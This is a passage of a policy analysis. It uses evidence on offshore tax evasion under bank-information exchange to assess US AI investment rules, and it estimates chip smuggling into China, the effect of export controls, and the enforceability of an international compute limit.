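Casi and colleagues used the same kind of deposit data to compare what residents of 41 EU and OECD countries held in six havens, including Switzerland and Hong Kong, with what they held in non-haven countries from late 2014 to late 2017. In the published version of the study (2020), haven deposits fell by 11.5% relative to the others. Deposits in the United States rose after January 2016, when banks in many countries began collecting the information to be exchanged. In the working paper, the estimated increase was 10.9% relative to other non-haven countries.

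About $45 billion left the havens and about $55 billion went to the United States, according to a summary of the published results. The United States must therefore have gained some money from elsewhere, perhaps from havens that the study did not cover. Some of the increase may also have been unrelated to secrecy, because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in December 2015, for the first time in nearly a decade, and higher rates attract deposits. The study checked that American economic growth had not diverged from that of other countries, but this does not rule out an effect of interest rates. The shift towards the United States is plausible, but its size is much less certain than that of the fall in the havens.

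### How much hidden money came to light

Deposit data show where money is held, but not whether its owner pays tax on it. Boas and colleagues could examine both because Denmark gave them every report it received from foreign banks, about 650,000 a year, along with tax returns, wealth records and data on cross-border bank transfers.

Danes who feared exposure could keep their money out of the reports by bringing it home before reporting began. The researchers therefore looked at transfers into Denmark from tax havens, comparing those from people's own accounts with payments from other people's accounts, such as wages and fees. The two followed the same trend from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange of bank information in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by about 150% relative to the others.

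For every krone that owners moved to Denmark, their recorded wealth there rose by about a krone, but their declared foreign wealth did not fall, as it would have if they had been declaring the money while it was abroad. Almost all of the increase in transfers came from the richest 1%.

Other Danes left their money abroad and began to declare it. The number who declared foreign financial income rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to nearly 50,000 in 2020. To find out what people were still concealing, the Danish tax authority audited 543 people whose banks had reported more income than they had declared. The audits covered nearly all of the 100 people with the largest gaps and a random sample of the rest.

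Without the CRS, Danes would have had an estimated 30.1 billion kroner (nearly $5 billion) hidden in foreign accounts in their own names by 2019.

| What happened to the money | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it home | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad but began to declare it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Owners did not declare it, but banks reported it | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remained out of the tax authority's sight | 7.3 | 24% |

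Auditors had recovered only part of the amount in the third row, so the actual fall was about 67%, and it would reach about 76% if they pursued the rest. Statistical uncertainty gives a range of 56% to 95%. An independent estimate, based on global investment data from before the CRS, puts Danes' hidden money at 27.2 billion kroner, so the starting figure is probably about right. The evidence is thinner for money Danes held through companies, which made up nearly half of the offshore household wealth that banks reported. Transfers from these accounts also surged, but the researchers could not trace money that moved between companies.

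A fall of about 70% is compatible with the much smaller 11.5% drop in haven deposits. An owner can start declaring an account without moving the money, and many haven deposits belong to companies that had nothing to hide. The deposit study also began in late 2014, after owners had already moved some of the money back to their home countries.

The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds worldwide in ten years. The estimate largely applies the Danish result to the rest of the world, but Denmark has a well-funded tax authority, and Parrinello warns that other countries may not see the same reduction. Parrinello adds that total offshore wealth has not fallen. Most of it stayed where it was, but tax authorities now know about more of it.

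South Africa shows what can happen with fewer resources. *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026) found that the foreign financial income people declared roughly doubled when the banks' reports began, but the reports implied that the true figure was about double the new amount. Officials did not systematically compare the reports with tax returns, so the average owner who left the income off a return was only about one percentage point more likely to be audited and corrected. The risk was higher for people who concealed large amounts, and they were the ones who had become more honest.

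### Where money stayed hidden

Some banks do not send the reports they owe. Boas and colleagues identified about 20,400 Danes who had moved money to or from their own account at a foreign bank in two consecutive years and so must have had an account in between. Danish officials could match only 48% of them to a bank's report. Officials can match only 68% of all reports to a person, which explains some of the missing matches. Allowing for this, the banks of about 30% of these account holders ((68 − 48) ÷ 68) had probably sent nothing, though these people owned only about 17% of the group's foreign wealth.

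Boas, Collin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* that the share of offshore wealth captured by the CRS ranges from 38% to 93% across the countries with the most detailed data. Parrinello cites a study which found that owners brought home up to 73% more money where havens enforced the rules strictly, and did not respond where enforcement was weak.

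A company can also keep its owner's name out of the reports by calling itself an active business. The bank must name the owner of a company that mostly holds investments, but not the owner of one that mostly sells goods or services. The company declares which kind it is, and the bank is supposed to check. In the 16 countries that Parrinello describes, companies and other legal entities held 48% of the reported wealth, and active ones held about half of that. Many are surely genuine businesses, but the data don't include their owners' names.

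Banks may also leave the reporting to others. Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank showed that it did not have to report 81% of the wealth held by its customers from participating countries. Investment funds, trust companies and wealth managers had to report it instead, and some of them belonged to the clients they were supposed to report on.

Other owners bought assets that the CRS does not cover. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. To close this gap, 76 countries had committed by January 2026 to exchanging data on crypto-assets and 26 to exchanging data on property, with the first exchanges due in 2028. Some people bought a second citizenship, for as little as $100,000, so that their bank would report them to the wrong country. After countries began selling passports, deposits in havens from those countries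 rose by about 50%.

### What carries over to AI investment

The CRS worked better than the treaties partly because it left fewer places to hide money. Nearly every government that taxes income benefits from finding its own residents' accounts, so many countries had a reason to put pressure on the havens. No comparable group of countries exists for AI, because the EU has no ban like the American one and China wants the investment. If Washington persuaded a few allies to exchange data on AI investments, deals would probably move to the financial centres that had not signed, much as hidden money did after 2009.

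FATCA is a more useful precedent, because the United States imposed it alone. It works because foreign banks have to report only on Americans, and the Treasury's investment rule also binds only Americans and the companies they control. A similar duty on foreign funds could expose American money in a Cayman or Singapore fund, but it could not stop a European investor from replacing the American. Tax authorities don't face this problem, because each person owes their own taxes.

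Officials enforcing the investment rule would also need different information than tax authorities do. A tax authority needs to know who owns an account and what it earns, while these officials need to know which company received the money and what that company does. Suppose a Californian puts $5 million into a Singapore fund, and the fund invests 30% of its money in an AI developer in Shanghai. A FATCA report could show the $5 million stake in the fund, but not the $1.5 million that reached Shanghai.

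The fund's bank could see a payment leave for a Cayman company but would not know whether that company trained AI models. Only the fund's manager, who chose the investment, would know. Parrinello wants to move the duty to report from funds to banks, which have more to lose if they break the rules. That would make tax evaders easier to find, but the manager would still have to describe any AI deals.

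Treasury officials also cannot search the data that governments already exchange. Countries share CRS data for tax purposes only, and the United States receives none because it is not a member. If the United States asked Singapore or the Cayman Islands to report what their funds own, those governments could reasonably ask what data they would get in return.

The Treasury now relies mostly on investors to report their own deals. Self-reporting can work poorly. Account holders in Switzerland declared little of their interest to tax authorities when they could choose whether to report it. Venture capital firms are probably more honest than people with secret bank accounts, because they have compliance lawyers and many people in a firm know about each deal. But the Treasury could check this only by comparing investors' notifications with records from someone else, as Denmark did with its bank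 reports.

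## How far leakage weakens the controls

The harm from a leak depends on how many AI chips Chinese developers already have. Smuggling 660,000 H100-equivalents into China would defeat the controls if the country had no other AI chips, but would hardly matter if it already had 50 million.

### Smuggled chips as a share of the total

By the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own factories. This figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases equal about a quarter of that supply. Subtracting the 452,000 smuggled and about a million rented abroad from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million gives a similar figure of 1.35 million.

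The table combines the 1.2 million with the low, middle and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled by the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Share of the computing power inside China | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Share if rented capacity abroad also counts | 12% | 23% | 42% |
| Share of the world's stock | 1.3% | 3% | 7% |

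The last row assumes a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents. That seems about right, because Epoch AI treated about a million as roughly 5% of the world total when it corrected its data in April 2026.

The second row shows that, at the middle estimate, Chinese developers would have about a third fewer machines in the country if smuggling had never happened. The last row shows that smuggling disturbs the world market very little. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 was about as much as the American developer xAI alone had at the time.

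A rough calculation suggests that smuggling and renting abroad have together cut the American lead over China in AI computing power by more than half. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An American share of 72% of the 22 million would be about 16 million. The United States would then have had 13 times as much as China without smuggling, and 8.5 times as much with it. Adding the million that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the ratio to about 5.5. The calculation is rough because some machines in America serve foreign customers.

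Chinese companies use about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of the world's stock, and would presumably have wanted more if there were no controls. If they would have wanted a quarter of the stock, or 5.5 million, then smuggling met 12% of that demand, renting met 18%, and nearly half went unmet.

All of these percentages could be well off. ChinaTalk found that its demand-side estimate of China's total chips depends mostly on the share of installed chips working at any moment, which it puts at 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 chips, so an error of 3.5 points would move it by about as many chips as Epoch AI's middle estimate of all smuggling.

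### What a smuggled chip is worth to its buyer

Smuggled chips usually cost more. Epoch AI puts grey-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so a developer paying them gets half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. In one case on Epoch's list, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the markup on a $180 million order was only 28%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions.

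The markup on smuggled chips is less of a deterrent than it looks, because the legal alternative was also expensive. Before the ban on the H20, Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $82,000 each. A smuggled H100 at twice its normal price of $25,000 would cost $50,000, so smuggling was the cheaper way to buy raw computing speed. The H20 is better at running finished models than this comparison suggests, because Nvidia kept its memory fast and H100-equivalents measure only operations per second.

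Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and there appears to be no public figure for how much working time buyers lose as a result. But the loss would have to be very large to matter compared with the other uncertainties. If buyers kept a tenth of the 660,000 smuggled chips as spares, about 600,000 would still be in use.

Where the chips end up matters more. Sellers told reporters about orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described a single order for 2,000. DeepSeek's V3 needed 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, so 2,000 H100s could repeat that run in about two months, but the largest American data centres are much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about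 China’s compute gap*, put that at roughly 7% of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would then have the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, about as much computing power as China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025.

Most of the smuggling deals are small orders, but most of the chips probably came through larger ones, since two large schemes account for more than 80% of the chips on Epoch AI's list. A developer cannot easily train a leading model on 500 separate lots of 1,200 chips, but it can still use them to run a model that answers customers' questions.

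### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

People familiar with Moonshot AI told Reuters in November 2026 that the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). American officials had been looking into Chinese developers' rentals of overseas computing power since the summer. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn their attention to how much these developers legally rent.

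If each release takes a fixed amount of computing, doubling the interval between releases means Moonshot would have half its current computing power, so at least half of what it uses must be overseas. ChinaTalk's figures imply an overseas share of a little over a third for Chinese companies as a whole. Moonshot may rely on rented chips more than most, or its staff may have exaggerated. Release dates also depend on things other than chips.

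The delay to the next flagship model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The company had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told Reuters that the delay was partly due to American companies' defences against distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. The new American rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released a 750-billion-parameter model and claimed that it performed as well as models three or four times its size.

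### The case that the controls have failed

The most detailed recent argument that the controls leak badly comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip market. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be a million H100s, or about twice that computing power if the chips were B200s. Both figures are above Epoch AI's middle estimate, although they presumably include chips that arrived in 2026.

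Part of the evidence is public. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, but this ratio is weak evidence by itself because China's figure includes Taiwanese servers that came through other countries. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers, and the average jumped in 2026. The firm puts the value of suspect trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more, not all of it shipped directly to China. Legal H200 sales could explain some of the Taiwanese figure, but not much of the Malaysian one, because Washington's concession on the H200 does not cover re-exports from third countries.

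Other critics point to the quality of Chinese models. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls gained time but pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology and rely less on large amounts of hardware. Kyle Chan explained how they use less computation in testimony to Congress in April 2026. Their models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have redesigned the step in which a model relates words to one another, one of the steps that take the most computation.

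A good Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it cannot make many, and each costs more. Chip controls should therefore affect the quality of the country's best model less than how many models China trains and how many customers it serves.

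Even that does not limit the spread of Chinese models outside China. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also run Chinese models. Once a developer publishes its model's weights, a cloud company in Texas can run the model for customers anywhere, without any chip leaking. If Washington aims to keep the world using American models, tighter customs checks in Kuala Lumpur will do little to help.

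### The case that the controls still bind

The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so smugglers have to grow at the same rate to keep their share. They delivered perhaps 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 and would have needed to deliver about 1.2 million in 2026. If the $11 billion of suspect trade consisted of servers at $400,000 each, it would amount to 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents if all the chips were B200s. That would be more than in 2025 but less than half of what smugglers would need to keep their share. The comparison is rough because the $11 billion is a minimum and does not cover the whole year.

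Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is three times Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers had delivered in two years. This is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concluded that smugglers were unlikely to deliver the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies.

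American policy explains only part of the remaining shortage. China's government has rationed imports of the H200, so Chinese companies would have fewer Nvidia chips than they want even if Washington licensed every order. The AI Futures Project also notes that Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. The controls fully explain that gap only if Chinese companies spent less because they could not get the chips, rather than because they had less money and fewer customers.

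### Factories in China and decisions in Washington

A third group of analysts thinks smuggling is a smaller problem than China's own chip production. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue that China has enough older chip-making machines to print millions of high-end processors in 2026, and that Huawei will package these into AI chips. They want the United States and its allies to restrict sales of such machines and the servicing of those already in China.

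AI chips need high-bandwidth memory as well as processors, and China makes little of it. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages give Nvidia a lead of about 100 to 1, which leaves Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced, it would have 11 times the supply and reach about 11%. Memory smuggling is therefore worth tracking separately, but even a leak that large would leave Huawei far behind.

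A change in American policy could have a much larger effect than smuggling. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. That would be more than four times the amount smuggled in Epoch AI's middle estimate. The actual number was far smaller. Grunewald estimates 40,000 chips, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would have paid for roughly 100,000.

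Supporters of selling chips to China reply that refusing to sell speeds up Chinese self-reliance. But Beijing kept promoting domestic chips after Washington offered it the H200. IFP, an American think tank, had predicted this, arguing that Beijing would use its procurement rules to keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington did.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the two influences. It measures the gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese companies. If the United States enforced its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the gap in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. The table shows the gap in 2030.

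| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and sell to China on terms | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce the controls strictly | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement multiplies the 2030 gap by 3.4 if Chinese production grows slowly and by about 1.7 if it grows fast, and nobody will know which for several years. Enforcement already doubles the gap in 2027, before the growth of China's own production becomes the main influence, which is a good reason to start early. The scenario combines three measures, so it does not show how much stopping smuggling would achieve alone. Rhodium Group says neither policy makes sense without first ending both smuggling and unregulated renting.

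For a developer that expects the decisive advances soon, the 2027 figure matters most and leakage is a serious problem. A sceptic who expects them to take ten years or more has reason to care about factories instead. The analyst Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article, predicted that the restrictions would help China win in the long term unless AI "does something in the short-term", according to ICLE, a law and economics centre.

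### Whether Chinese developers are short of money or chips

An investment leak matters most if Chinese AI companies are short of money, and there is some evidence that they are. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spend a quarter as much as American ones and pay prices 60% higher. Together, these differences would give American companies 6.4 times as much computing power, mostly because of the gap in spending.

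The grey market suggests the opposite, because companies would not pay twice the maker's price for chips they could easily get. The two kinds of evidence probably describe different companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent earn large sums from other businesses but seem to be short of chips. Start-ups such as Zhipu and Moonshot are more likely to be short of both money and chips.

Even if the investment rules failed completely, China would probably gain much less hardware than it already gets through chip smuggling. Before the rules, Americans probably supplied Chinese AI companies with about $8 billion over seven years, or $1.1 billion a year. If all of that money still got through and the companies spent it on smuggled chips at $46,500 to $62,000 each (1.5 to 2 times the $31,000 average in Epoch AI's data), they would get 18,000 to 25,000 chips a year. That is less than a tenth of the 280,000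 chips that smugglers may have delivered in 2025.

This leaves out the advice and contacts American investors bring, which Treasury says are its main concern. It also assumes that chips stay scarce. If Washington allowed large sales of H200s, or if Chinese factories caught up, any company with money could buy computing power, and foreign investment would matter more.

### When some countries stay outside a limit

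Some supporters of tight controls, including the American developer Anthropic, argue that AI capable of building its own successors would be dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of frontier development. Rhodium Group notes that, on this view, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. An agreement between the two would still require its members to keep chips from countries outside it.

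Leakage does far more damage to an agreement of this kind than to an export control. Under an export control, the United States keeps using all its own chips, so a rival with 3% of the world's stock remains well behind. Members of an agreement deliberately give up their lead, so an outsider can overtake them with just enough chips to exceed the limit.

Suppose members agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Treasury bans investment. DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of that, so a run at the limit would need about 8.5 million chip-hours. An outsider could finish it in 90 days with about 3,900 chips. These would cost less than $200 million at $50,000 each, draw about 6 megawatts, and make up about 0.02% of the world's stock. Western governments cut the flow of European military goods to Russia to 8% of its normal level. If members did the same with chips,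 an outsider that would otherwise have bought 200,000 would still get 16,000, enough for four such runs at once.

A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be much easier to enforce. A run at that level would take 390,000 chips, close to 600 megawatts and nearly $20 billion. Nobody could hide a data centre of that size. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Horinger, which uses less than a third as much power, largely from satellite images. But members would have to accept much more powerful models before the limit applied, and any fixed limit allows more capable models as developers learn to train with fewer operations.

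The effect of leakage also depends on which countries stay outside the agreement. A small country without chip factories gets all its chips from abroad, so enforcement at members' borders could largely decide what it can train. China makes some of its own chips and already has enough for hundreds of runs at the lower limit, so an agreement without China would fail however well members enforced their customs rules. Companies from member countries could also avoid the limit by using data centres in a country outside the agreement. Members would then need something like the American rule on remote access. Its threshold of about 760 H100s would cover a 3,900-chip cluster even if the tenant split it among five linked sites.
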